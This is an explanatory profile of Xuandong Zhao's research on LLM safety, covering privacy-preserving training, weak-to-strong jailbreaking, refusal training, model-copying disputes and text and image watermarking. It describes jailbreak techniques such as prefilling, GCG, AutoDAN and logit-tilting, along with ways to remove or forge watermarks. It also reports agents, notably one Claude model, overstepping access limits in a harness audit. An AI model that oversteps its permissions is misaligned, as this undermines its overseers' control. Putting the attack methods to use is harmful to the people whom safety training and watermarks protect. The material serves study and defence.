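# Xuandong Zhao on weak-to-strong jailbreaking, LLM watermarking and reward hacking

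## Zhao's career and the ideas his research uses

Xuandong Zhao is a computer scientist who works on the safety of generative AI, mainly of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He studies how people get round the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and how to mark AI-made text and images so that a detector can recognise them. More recently, he has studied models that learn to collect a reward in training without getting better at the task. Nearly all of this is joint work, and on some papers a student or colleague is the lead author.

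### Career

Zhao studied for a bachelor's degree in computer science at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou from 2015 to 2019. His first papers there applied neural networks to medical scans. According to his student homepage, he began a PhD at UC Santa Barbara in September 2019 under Yu-Xiang Wang and Lei Li. He also interned at Alibaba, Microsoft and Google. He worked on privacy at Google in the summer of 2023, according to *Xuandong Zhao*, a profile on the recruiting site Stackforce.

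ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, has 29 entries for Zhao up to the end of 2025. Several are workshop and conference versions of the same papers. Four of the five entries for 2023 are about watermarks.

He then moved to UC Berkeley as a postdoc with Dawn Song, a computer security researcher. Stackforce dates the move to June 2024. He is also listed as a mentor at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with established researchers. He gave Berkeley as his affiliation on two papers in May 2026, so he held the post at least until then. The recruiting profile, a weak source, also lists him as on the job market, and he may have moved since.

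### Proofs about privacy

Language models sometimes repeat their training text word for word, including people's names and addresses. In *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, Zhao, Li and Wang (2022) looked for a way to train a model on text that contains secrets and prove a limit on how much the model can reveal.

Software can delete secrets from the data before training, but it misses some. The standard mathematical remedy, differential privacy, adds random noise during training so that no single example leaves a detectable trace. It protects every sentence equally, whether or not the sentence contains a secret, and the noise makes the model worse. Zhao and his advisers wanted to protect only the secret itself, such as the number in "My SSN is 123-45-6789", and not the fact that somebody typed in a social security number.

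Their definition compares two training sets. D contains a secret x, and D′ is the same text with a blank in place of x. A training procedure A, which involves some randomness, keeps x confidential to the degree (ε, δ) if, for every set S of models that could come out of training,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If ε and δ are both zero, training with the secret and training with the blank produce the same models with the same probabilities, so nobody can learn the secret from the model. As ε grows, the two cases become easier to tell apart. The guarantee limits only what the model reveals, so an attacker who could have guessed the secret without the model still can.

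The method, confidentially redacted training or CRT, has four steps:

1. Where a sentence occurs more than once, blank out every copy after the first.
2. Run a screening program over the text and blank out whatever it labels as secret.
3. Run a second, more cautious screen. Any sentence it flags goes into a private pile, along with every sentence that now has a blank. The rest form a public pile.
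4. Train normally on the public pile and with differential privacy on the private one, alternating between them.

If the first screen misses a share γ of the secrets, and the attacker has only a rough prior idea of what a secret might be, the guarantee provably improves from ε to ln(1 + γ(e^ε − 1)). With ε = 1 and a screen that misses one secret in ten, the formula gives about 0.16, and δ also shrinks tenfold. With δ held fixed, the paper reports 0.12, which lowers the factor e^ε from 2.7 to about 1.13. The guarantee then depends heavily on the cautious screen, because the share of secrets it misses counts directly toward δ. A developer without a good cautious screen can put every sentence in the private pile, which lowers quality somewhat.

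To test the method, Zhao and colleagues planted ten random six-digit ID numbers in the training text as fake secrets, repeating each one twenty times. They ranked all million possible numbers by how likely the trained model was to produce them, and converted each secret's rank into an "exposure" score, which is 19.93 for a number ranked first and about 1 for one in the middle. Under CRT the score stayed close to zero. Ordinary training on redacted text did as well when the screen was perfect, but its exposure rose sharply once the screen missed some secrets. An earlier method that added noise only around the secrets it had found failed in the same way. The models were small even for 2022 (GPT-2 and an older design called an LSTM), and one of the two datasets was simulated, but the proof does not depend on the size of the model.

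### Two papers on agents

In 2026 Zhao co-authored two studies of agents, language models that carry out tasks using tools, files and messages. An agent runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and permissions. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 210 office, shopping, health and similar tasks with explicit limits on what the agent could access, and logged every step instead of checking only the final answer. They found that a model that is good at finishing tasks is not necessarily good at staying within the limits. Of seven models in the same harness, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest completion score, 0.74, and the lowest score for respecting the limits, 0.34. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 for completion and 0.77 for respecting the limits.

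Part of this could be because an agent that does more has more chances to overstep, and violations did rise with the number of actions. But that can't explain all of it, because when Liu and colleagues set a threshold of 80% task completion, Gemini's safety score was still 0.76 and Opus's was 0.35.

The other study, *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested four memory systems that summarise an agent's conversations, store the summaries and retrieve them later. Using a stronger language model in the memory system did not improve results on most tasks and sometimes worsened them, partly because stronger models can write wordier notes that clutter the agent's context. In one failure, the original text described a character who builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored notes included the clockwork and a motivation chart but left out the threshold,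 so the agent could not work out that 5 out of 10 was too low. Garg and colleagues conclude that the design of these systems limits their performance more than the model's intelligence does. The test conversations were all synthetic, so the results are better evidence of particular weaknesses than of performance in everyday use.

### How a language model picks its next token

Most of Zhao's work on jailbreaks and text watermarks deals with how a model produces its output one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word, and language models read and write in these units. Real models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens or more, but a toy model with four is enough to show the mechanism: "Sure", "Sorry", "here" and "no".

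Suppose a user asks the toy model how to break into a car. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities: raise e to the power of each logit, then divide by the total, so that the results add up to 1. For a token i with logit z_i,

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

With logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the four powers are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1. They add up to 12.11, so "Sure" has a probability of 7.39/12.11, or 61%. The four probabilities together are the model's next-token distribution.

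The program that runs the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. It can do this by dividing a line from 0 to 1 into four stretches, each as long as one token's probability, and picking a random point on the line. "Sure" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.610 and "Sorry" the stretch from there to 0.835, so a draw of 0.70 yields "Sorry". If someone asks the same question a hundred times, about 61 of the answers will start with "Sure".

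The model adds the drawn token to the text and computes four new logits for the next position. If the logit of "here" after "Sure" is 3 and the others are 0, "here" has a probability of 87%. The probability of the whole answer "Sure here" is the product of the two steps' probabilities, 0.610 × 0.870, or 53%. Real models build long answers the same way, with each new distribution depending on all the text so far.

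### What safety training changes

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers from which it computes its logits, and leaves the vocabulary and the random draw as they were. In the toy model, suppose that it lowers the first-step logit of "Sure" by 2 and raises that of "Sorry" by 2:

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after | Term in the KL divergence |
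|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 2 | 0.610 | 0 | 0.043 | −0.115 |
| Sorry | 1 | 0.225 | 3 | 0.870 | 1.179 |
| here | 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.043 | −0.028 |
| no | 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.043 | −0.028 |

"Here" and "no" lose probability although their logits have not moved, because all four tokens share the same total.

The last column measures how far apart the two distributions are. The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is

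KL(P‖Q) = Σ_i P(i) · ln(P(i)/Q(i)).

Here P is the distribution after safety training and Q is the one before. For "Sorry" the term is 0.870 × ln(0.870/0.225), or about 1.18, and the four terms add up to 1.01. Single terms can be negative, but the sum never is, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. The sum also depends on the order of P and Q, and swapping them here gives 1.42.

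Now suppose that safety training changed only the first step, so that after "Sure" both versions still give "here" a probability of 87%. The KL divergence at the second step is then zero. The chance of "Sure here" still drops from 53% to about 4%, entirely because of the first token. If someone forces that token to be "Sure", the safety-trained toy model continues just as the original would. How far real models share this weakness matters a great deal for Zhao's paper on weak-to-strong jailbreaking. A jailbreak is a method of making a safety-trained model answer requests it should refuse.

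Access to a model's logits depends on how the model is released. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so its users can read every logit, change the logits before a token is drawn, or train the model further. Someone who uses a closed model through a website usually sees only the finished text.

### Rewards, watermarks and false alarms

A reward model is a second model that scores answers during training. Its developers train it on human preferences, typically by showing people two answers to the same question and recording which one they prefer. In the toy example, it might give "Sorry no" a score of 1 and "Sure here" −1.

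In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score to keep the language model close to the original. The penalty grows with the KL divergence between the two.

Safety training often takes this form, but the method is general. Its weakness, wherever it is used, is that the score is only a proxy for what people want. Zhao's work on reward hacking deals with models that raise the score without getting better at what it was meant to measure. For some tasks, such as arithmetic or coding, a program can check the answer directly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives these "verifiable rewards" as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning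 models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

A watermark is a hidden signal in a model's output that a detector can find. In the toy model, the developer could secretly pick two of the four tokens and raise their logits a little at every step. No single answer would look odd, but over a long text the favoured tokens would appear more often than expected, and a detector with the secret list could count them. Zhao's Unigram-Watermark uses a fixed list of this kind.

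A detector's false positive rate is the share of unmarked or human-made items that it wrongly flags. Suppose the toy detector flags any 20-token text with at least 15 tokens on the list, and each token in an unmarked text has a 50% chance of being on the list, independently of the others. The detector would then flag about 2% of unmarked texts by chance, or about 200 of every 10,000 people who wrote their own text.

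## Attacks on language models: jailbreaking and copying

### Safety training that fades after the first words

In the toy model, safety training changed only the first token, so forcing that token undid the training. Real models have a milder form of the same weakness. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, compared safe and unsafe versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. (Zhao and Xianjun Yang contributed equally, and the paper first appeared in 2024.) At each position, they gave both versions the same preceding text and measured the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions.

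Averaged over 500 samples, the divergence between the safe and unsafe versions was largest at the start of an answer and fell as the answer went on. The two versions also shared more than half of their ten most likely tokens, and the overlap grew as the text got longer. A safe model usually refuses in its first few words, but if its answer already begins harmfully, it tends to carry on. Zhao and colleagues cite two other groups with similar findings. They also found that a larger safe model diverged more from the unsafe one, and took this as a sign of better resistance. But the unsafe model had 7 billion parameters and the larger safe one 13 billion, so the difference in size could explain some of the divergence.

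The attack exploits this weakness: small models can tilt a much larger model's word choices as it writes. Zhao and colleagues report success rates of over 99% on two sets of harmful requests. On one of them, AdvBench, the five target models gave harmful answers at these rates:

| Model | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 0.2% | 99.2% |
| Llama2-13B | 1.3% | 99.4% |
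| Baichuan2-13B | 67.7% | 99.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 85.0% | 100% |
| InternLM-20B | 92.1% | 100% |

The two Llama results are the stronger evidence that the attack works. The 100% success rate on Vicuna and InternLM is weaker evidence, because those models answered most of the requests without the attack. The attack did make their answers more harmful. Vicuna's average harmfulness score, as graded by GPT-4, rose from 3.1 to 4.2, while the unattacked Llama2-70B averaged 1.0. All five models date from 2023. The attack needs access to a model's logits, and the authors did not test it on closed models.

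Anyone who holds a model's parameters can already retrain it to be unsafe, but the authors argue that the weak-to-strong attack takes less computing power. Retraining a model with 70 billion parameters takes a lot of it, and the attack doesn't change the large model's parameters. On three 13-billion-parameter models, retraining produced harmful answers to 94% to 98% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 99% to 100% for the attack, so the practical difference is mostly the computing power required. That difference matters to an amateur but much less to a well-funded group, and one group that retrains a model can share the result with everyone else.

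### A weak defence, and the case for publishing

Zhao and colleagues also tried a defence called gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to make the example answers more likely, while gradient ascent adjusts them to make those answers less likely. They ran 100 steps of it on Llama2-13B with 200 harmful questions and answers. The model's score on a set of school maths problems barely changed (from 35.03% to 34.95% in one version of the test). The defence lowered the success rate of attacks that only vary how the program draws tokens by 20 to 40 percentage points. It lowered that of weak-to-strong jailbreaking by only 5 to 10 points, so if the attack started near 99%, it still worked about nine times in ten.

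The authors published their method and code, though they acknowledge that people could misuse the work. They argue that responsible researchers can only fix weaknesses they know about, and that openness will make open-weight models safer in the long run. Their universities' ethics boards approved the study.

The case against publishing the attack is that nobody can recall an open-weight model. A developer can train the next version better, but copies already downloaded stay vulnerable. The published defence hardly worked. The authors' reply on cost also makes disclosure harder to defend, because the more the attack lowers the cost of misuse, the more its publication helps people who could not have afforded retraining. Their argument for openness is much stronger for the diagnosis, which other researchers need to design better training, than for working code.

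### Training a model to recover in the middle of an answer

A year after the first version of that paper, Zhao's group used the diagnosis to design a different kind of safety training. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) starts from a fault in direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular and simpler alternative to RLHF. DPO needs no separate reward model and trains a model on pairs of answers, in this case a refusal and a harmful answer.

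Let r_s be the refusal's probability divided by its probability in a frozen copy of the original model, and r_h the same ratio for the harmful answer. DPO minimises

−ln σ(β ln r_s − β ln r_h),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a setting. The size of each training step is proportional to

r_h^β / (r_s^β + r_h^β).

At the start, both ratios are 1 and this weight is 0.5. Suppose the harmful answer then becomes 200 times less likely and the refusal half as likely. With β at 0.5, the value in the paper's experiments, the weight falls to 0.09. Training has almost stopped, although the model is less likely to give that refusal than it was at the start. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which DPO does not control and which may also be harmful.

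The replacement, dual-objective optimization for refusal or DOOR, trains for two things at once:

1. **Refusing late.** The training program takes a harmful request, adds the first few words of a harmful answer, and trains the model to refuse from there. It varies the number of words at random, so the model practises stopping at different points.
2. **Unlearning.** The program also lowers the probability of the harmful answers themselves. This push weakens as they become rarer, which helps to keep the training from damaging the rest of the model.

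The push towards refusal keeps its full weight throughout. A variant called W-DOOR gives extra weight to tokens that turn an answer towards refusal, such as "cannot". It finds them by comparing a safety-trained model with the original. At the paper's setting, a token gets double weight if the safety-trained model makes it 32 times more likely. Both versions also train on harmless requests to preserve the model's general ability.

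Zhao and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3-8B with four kinds of attack. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. GCG and AutoDAN search automatically for wording that gets the model to comply, and a multi-turn attack works up to the harmful request over several messages. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
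|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
| Late refusal only | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 21.3% |

Most of the gain against prefilling comes from training the model to refuse even after it has started to answer, an idea other researchers had already published. Unlearning and the extra weights add a few points. Representation rerouting, a rival method that changes the model's internal activity, did worse against prefilling but clearly better against the other three attacks. W-DOOR barely lowered the model's score on a common-sense test, from 57.7% to 57.3%, but slightly raised the share of harmless questions it refused, from 40.9% to 44.0%.

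This training affects more than the first few words of an answer. With DPO, the KL divergence from the original model was concentrated in the first few tokens. Practice at late refusal made the divergence larger and more even across later positions, and W-DOOR made it larger still. The authors measured this on the training data, with models of 2 and 8 billion parameters, so the result shows that deeper safety training is possible, but not how deep it goes in the commercial models of 2026. The multi-turn results also suggest that a model can learn to stop in the middle of one answer and still give in over a long conversation. The authors suspect this is because the training data lacks long conversations.

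### The dispute over copied models

Some people try to get round a model's restrictions to copy it by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of prompting American models to write out their reasoning step by step, despite the providers' restrictions. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that such reasoning teaches another model methods as well as facts.

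In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens, partly through resellers that hide where requests come from. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to its use on a huge scale in breach of American companies' terms. Earlier in the year, according to Lawfare, Anthropic had counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese labs and its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

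A lot of money and prestige depends on the claim. DeepSeek became famous partly for a reported training cost of $5.6 million, and Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, highlights the agencies' charge that this figure omits the cost of the distilled data. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The agencies say that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that they infer this without direct evidence.

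They also say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. They may have meant a different version of a DeepSeek model, and the discrepancy doesn't refute the wider charge, but it shows why a test that outsiders could check would be useful.

### Hiding a wave in a model's answers

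Zhao worked on such a test as a PhD student, before ChatGPT came out. In *Distillation-Resistant Watermarking for Model Protection in NLP*, Zhao, Li and Wang (2022) aimed to mark a model's answers so that any model trained on them would inherit the mark. The mark identifies a copied model, whereas most of Zhao's later watermarks identify AI-made text or images.

The models in the 2022 paper classify text. Given a film review, for example, such a model returns a probability that the review is negative. The method works as follows:

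1. The owner picks a secret key: one target class (say, "negative"), a frequency f and a set of random numbers.
2. For each request, the program uses the key to turn one token of the input into a number g between 0 and 1. Without the key, these numbers look random.
3. The program replaces the target class's probability p with (p + ε(1 + cos(f·g))) / (1 + 2ε), and adjusts the other classes so that the total stays at 1. The setting ε controls the strength of the mark.
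4. A copier trains a new model on the answers, and the new model learns the wave along with everything else.
5. To test a suspect, the owner sends it many inputs, computes g for each one and arranges the suspect's answers in order of g. A standard tool from astronomy for finding regular cycles in unevenly spaced data then measures how strong the wave is at frequency f compared with other frequencies.

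With ε at 0.2, a 90% probability moves between 64% and 93% depending on g. The paper uses a frequency of 16, which gives about two and a half waves as g goes from 0 to 1. Someone with the wrong key puts the answers in the wrong order and sees only noise.

The most probable class stays the same unless the model was already unsure. For a model with two classes and accurate probabilities, Zhao and colleagues prove that the expected loss of accuracy is at most τ(0.5 + ε) times the share of inputs with a probability within ε of 50%, where τ is the share of answers that carry the mark. If the program marks half the answers and one input in twenty is that uncertain, the expected loss is below 2 percentage points. For services that return a single label instead of probabilities, the program draws the label at random from the altered distribution. This lowers accuracy more, from 92.8% to 88.4% on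 film reviews.

On each of four tasks, the authors compared ten copies with twenty models that had not learned from marked answers. The wave's strength was above 16 in every copy and below 5 in every other model. The mark fails if the copier makes only a few requests or if marked answers are a small part of the training data. If the service returns full probabilities, the copier can also erase the mark by keeping only the most probable class.

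### From labels to sentences

Zhao, Wang and Li (2023), in *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking*, extended the idea to models that write text. They use learning theory to argue that copying is tempting because it takes less data. To bring a model's error within e of the best possible, a developer needs on the order of 1/e² examples of raw data, but only on the order of 1/e if a good model labels them. For a gap of 1%, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples compared with 100.

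The program splits the vocabulary at random into two halves. At every step it adds up the probabilities of the tokens in each half, then applies the same wave to the first total and the opposite wave to the second. If each half starts at 50%, the first half's share varies between 36% and 64%. The value of g depends on the second token of the user's input, so some inputs shift the whole answer towards one half of the vocabulary and others shift it towards the other half, and the mark can't be identified from any particular word.

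The owner or a neutral arbitrator looks for the mark by reading the suspect model's next-token probabilities and checking whether the first half's share rises and falls with g. In one translation experiment, the model's written text alone was enough to detect the mark, with a signal of 8.35 against a threshold of 5.

The authors ranked 20 copies and 30 independent models by signal strength on two translation datasets and one dataset of short stories. Every copy ranked above every independent model, for a score of 100. When the copier randomly swapped words for synonyms, the score fell to 87–93, compared with 60–69 for two earlier methods that hide the mark in the choice of synonyms. Translation quality hardly changed.

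The method did much worse on small copies. With only two layers in each half of the network, the scores were 64 and 54, compared with about 40 for a random ranking. The method also needed about half of the copier's training data to be marked text. No independent model crossed the threshold, but only 30 were tested, which is too few to support a serious accusation. If the test wrongly flagged one independent model in ten, it would still flag none in a sample of 30 about 4% of the time.

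### Do such marks work on today's models?

The best evidence at a larger scale comes from other watermarks. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tests 1,200 models distilled from a teacher with 14 billion parameters. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its detector identified 79% of the copies for the type of watermark easiest to trace and 45% for a harder one. The best earlier detector that also worked without access to a model's internals identified 29% and 1.3%. This is far stronger evidence than a test on 30 models that were not copies, though 14 billion parameters is still small for 2026.

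Watermarking a model's answers does not make them less useful to someone copying the model. In *TextSeal* (2026), models distilled from a 14-billion-parameter teacher improved by 10% to 15% on school maths problems, with no significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked teacher text. It may also be possible to remove a watermark. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes one that passes to a new model through a teacher's scores alone. This watermark remained detectable after further training, but training aimed at removing it weakened it.

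Anthropic has put watermarks in the text of Claude models released since August 2026, according to *Watermark Basins*. That is too late to detect most of the copying that the US agencies describe. NSA, CISA and FBI also list twelve models from four American companies as DeepSeek's sources. If a copier draws on that many, each company's mark may cover only a small part of the training data, and both of Zhao's methods fail in that case. Even a clear detection could be disputed, because text from popular chatbots is all over the internet and a developer's model could pick up a mark from it without the developer ever having an account.

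## Watermarks and the detection of AI-made text and images

### One secret list of favoured tokens

A watermark that identifies AI-made text has to survive editing, because people can change or rephrase the text before anyone checks it. Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, designed Unigram-Watermark for this purpose. It simplifies an earlier watermark by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which uses the preceding token to pick a new random list of favoured tokens at every position. Unigram-Watermark keeps the same list throughout, like the toy watermark described earlier. A secret key puts a random share γ of the vocabulary on a "green" list and the rest on a "red" one, and the program adds a fixed amount δ to the logit of each green token. The detector needs the key but not the model or the prompt. For a text of n tokens, it computes

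z = (green count − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ)).

The score z is how many standard deviations the count is above what chance would give. In most experiments, γ was 0.5 and δ was 2. If the green tokens have half the probability at some step, a δ of 2 raises their share to 88%. When one token already has nearly all the probability, the boost changes little, so predictable text carries a weaker watermark.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens and 150 are green. Then z is (150 − 100)/√50, or 7.07, which is above the paper's threshold of 6. If tokens were independent, an unmarked text would pass that threshold about one time in a billion. But writers repeat words, and the detector counts a green word each time it appears. Zhao and colleagues prove a looser limit on false positives that allows for repetition, and offer a second detector that counts each distinct token once. In their main tests, the ordinary detector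 flagged no unmarked texts and found 94% to 100% of the marked ones.

They also prove a theorem that limits how far editing can lower z. For texts like this one, the printed formula limits the fall to (1 + γ/2)η/√n after η edits, where each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. Twelve edits would then leave z at 6.01 or more, so the detector would still catch the text.

That guarantee is too strong. Replacing eight green tokens with red ones leaves 142, and z drops to 5.94. The formula seems to lack a factor of 1/√(γ(1 − γ)), which is 2 here, and a direct count shows that the example text remains detectable after any 7 edits. The theorem is still right that longer texts can withstand many more edits. With 750 green tokens out of 1,000, the detector would still detect the watermark after any 155 edits.

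Rewriting a whole text changes far more tokens than that. The authors had several programs paraphrase or summarise watermarked text from a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the share of these rewritten texts that each detector still caught at a 1% false positive rate. OpenGen contains continuations of Wikipedia passages, and LFQA contains answers to questions from Reddit.

| Rewriting program | Kirchenbauer, OpenGen | Unigram, OpenGen | Kirchenbauer, LFQA | Unigram, LFQA |
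|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.5% | 86.6% | 32.7% | 44.2% |
| DIPPER, milder setting | 38.6% | 72.9% | 37.2% | 63.9% |
| DIPPER, stronger setting | 49.0% | 77.7% | 43.2% | 69.3% |
| BART | 34.2% | 59.0% | 45.7% | 65.6% |

Unigram-Watermark did better than the Kirchenbauer scheme in every test. In the Kirchenbauer scheme, each token's list of favored tokens depends on the token before it, so changing one token can also weaken the watermark in the next. But Unigram's detector still missed more than half of the LFQA answers that the 2023 version of ChatGPT had rewritten.

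### Can an attacker learn the list?

With a fixed list, someone who collects enough watermarked text can notice which words appear unusually often. Zhao and colleagues accept this drawback but argue that robustness matters more in practice. To see how much damage an attacker could do, they estimated the list from 700,000 watermarked tokens and automatically replaced green words with red synonyms.

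They measured detection by the chance that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, which is 50% for a useless detector. That chance fell from 100% to about 93% with the best estimates of the list, and to 84% with the true list. The text became much worse. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts it, rose from 45 to about 190.

This reply is much less convincing now, because much of the damage came from crude synonym swapping and a current language model could reword the text more smoothly. The experiment also tested only evasion, but an attacker who knows the list can add the watermark to human-written text so that it appears to come from the model. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev evaded and forged several related watermarks, with an average success rate above 80% at a cost of under $50.

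They also attacked watermarks whose lists change with the preceding tokens, so giving up the fixed list makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Zhao and colleagues also suggest replacing the list occasionally. That limits how much text an attacker can collect for one list, but the detector then has to try all the old lists, and each one it tries adds to the chance of a false alarm.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. This method uses a secret key and the few preceding words to choose each word from the likely options. Because the watermark favours different words in different contexts, an attacker can't find it by counting words.

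### Permute-and-Flip

*Permute-and-Flip* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2024) had already introduced a watermark based on the same principle, replacing the random numbers behind each choice with numbers that a key holder can reproduce. Their watermark comes with a new decoder, the rule the program uses to pick a token from the logits.

The decoder shuffles the vocabulary and goes through it in the new order. For each token it flips a weighted coin, which comes up heads with probability

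e^((u − u*)/T),

where u is the token's logit and u* is the highest logit. The temperature T is a setting that makes the choice more random as it rises. The first token to get heads becomes the next token.

In the toy model from earlier, the logits are 2 for "Sure", 1 for "Sorry" and 0 for each of the other two. When T is 1, the coin for "Sure" always lands heads, the coin for "Sorry" does so 37% of the time, and the coin for each of the other two does so 14% of the time. Averaged over all possible orders, "Sure" is chosen 72% of the time, compared with 61% under ordinary sampling.

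A decoder is L-stable if changing each logit by at most d never changes the logarithm of any token's probability by more than L·d. Ordinary sampling and Permute-and-Flip are both 2/T-stable, where T is the temperature. At T = 1, for example, errors of up to 0.1 in the logits can't raise any token's probability by more than about 22%. Always taking the top token is not stable for any L, because a tiny change in the logits can put a different token on top.

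"Optimally stable" means that if an equally stable decoder picks tokens with a higher average logit than Permute-and-Flip in one case, it must do worse in another. Permute-and-Flip never has a lower average logit than ordinary sampling, and in the best case it halves the average shortfall from the top logit. These results come from McKenna and Sheldon's 2020 work on differential privacy, and Zhao and colleagues applied them to language models. A higher average logit doesn't guarantee better writing, because always taking the top token gives the highest average but makes the text very repetitive.

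The coin flips are equivalent to dividing each logit by T, adding a random number and choosing the token with the highest sum. To add the watermark, the program computes these numbers from a secret key and the preceding tokens. Someone with the key can recompute them and check whether the chosen tokens had unusually large ones. For unmarked text with no repeated phrases, the distribution of the total score is known exactly, so the owner can set the false positive rate in advance.

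In a test where Llama 2 continued passages from web pages, the detector found 98.4% of the marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 98.8% for a similar watermark by Scott Aaronson. The text's perplexity was 8.3 with the new watermark and 11.4 with Aaronson's. On a set of questions and answers, where the wording was more predictable, the detection rates were 81.0% for the new watermark and 85.8% for Aaronson's. The new decoder makes more predictable choices at the same temperature, which leaves less room for a mark.

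### Removing watermarks from images

Images offer far more room for a hidden signal than text does, and many image watermarks take the traditional approach of making tiny changes to the pixels. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2024), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues proved that these watermarks are unavoidably vulnerable to generative models, which can redraw a picture so that it looks almost the same but the signal is gone.

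Their proof uses the fact that an invisible pixel-level mark leaves the picture very close to the original. A process that makes nearby pictures statistically hard to tell apart therefore does the same to the marked and unmarked versions, so any detector must miss many marked pictures or wrongly flag many unmarked ones. Differential privacy uses the same reasoning, with a secret in place of the watermark. In experiments on four pixel-level watermarks, the method removed marks more reliably than earlier attacks and left better images.

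The theorem does not cover semantic watermarks, which change what the picture shows, such as its layout or the shape of an object. The marked picture differs greatly from the one the model would otherwise have made, and a faithful copy keeps the mark. The best-known example is Tree-Ring, which hides a pattern in the random noise an image model starts from. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK*, a survey of watermarking research, that Tree-Ring lowers the quality and variety of the images and that neural networks can easily learn its pattern.

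Gunn, Zhao and Song (2025), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, tried to keep the advantages of a semantic watermark without these faults. Their program chooses the starting noise with a pseudorandom error-correcting code, so it looks like ordinary noise to anyone without the key. Someone with the key can estimate the starting noise from the finished picture and recognise the code even if many of its parts are wrong.

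"Undetectable" here means that no efficient program without the key can tell the marked model from the unmarked one, however many images it requests. The watermark therefore can't lower any quality score that a computer can efficiently calculate, including scores for the variety of a whole set of images. The proof depends on standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, and it doesn't cover whether the mark survives an attack. In experiments with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the attacks then known could remove the mark only by visibly spoiling the image.

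*Erasing the Invisible* (2025) reports on a public contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 to remove watermarks from images. Entrants knew which type of watermark they were attacking in one part of the contest but not in the other. The winning team reported removing 95.7% of the marks with little damage to the images. The result is a reason for caution about tests that use only a fixed list of published attacks, because attackers who can adapt to a watermark do much better. Gunn, Zhao and Song had tested their undetectable watermark only against such a list when they published it.

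### Detecting AI text without a watermark

A post-hoc detector estimates whether a text is AI-made without relying on a watermark, so it can be used on text from any model. Some detectors look for statistical patterns, such as frequent use of likely words, and others are trained on examples of human and AI text.

In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li (2025) tested seven detectors on kinds of text and models that were new to the detectors. They also varied the prompts, as a student trying to avoid detection might. At a false positive rate of 1%, some detectors caught none of the AI text in some settings. Average accuracy can hide this, so they argue for reporting how much AI text a detector catches at a fixed, low false positive rate. They tested research tools from 2023 and 2024, and newer commercial detectors may do better.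 But Zhao and colleagues point out in the survey that no post-hoc detector has a proven limit on false positives.

A much easier task is to estimate how much AI text a large collection contains. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), Liang, Izzo and colleagues, including Zhao, did this for peer reviews. They measured how often certain adjectives appear in human reviews and in reviews they generated with a language model, then looked for the mixture of the two that best matched the reviews they were studying. For four AI conferences held after ChatGPT came out, they estimated that a language model had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text. The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. In tests on mixtures with a known share of AI text, the estimate was off by less than 2.4 percentage points.

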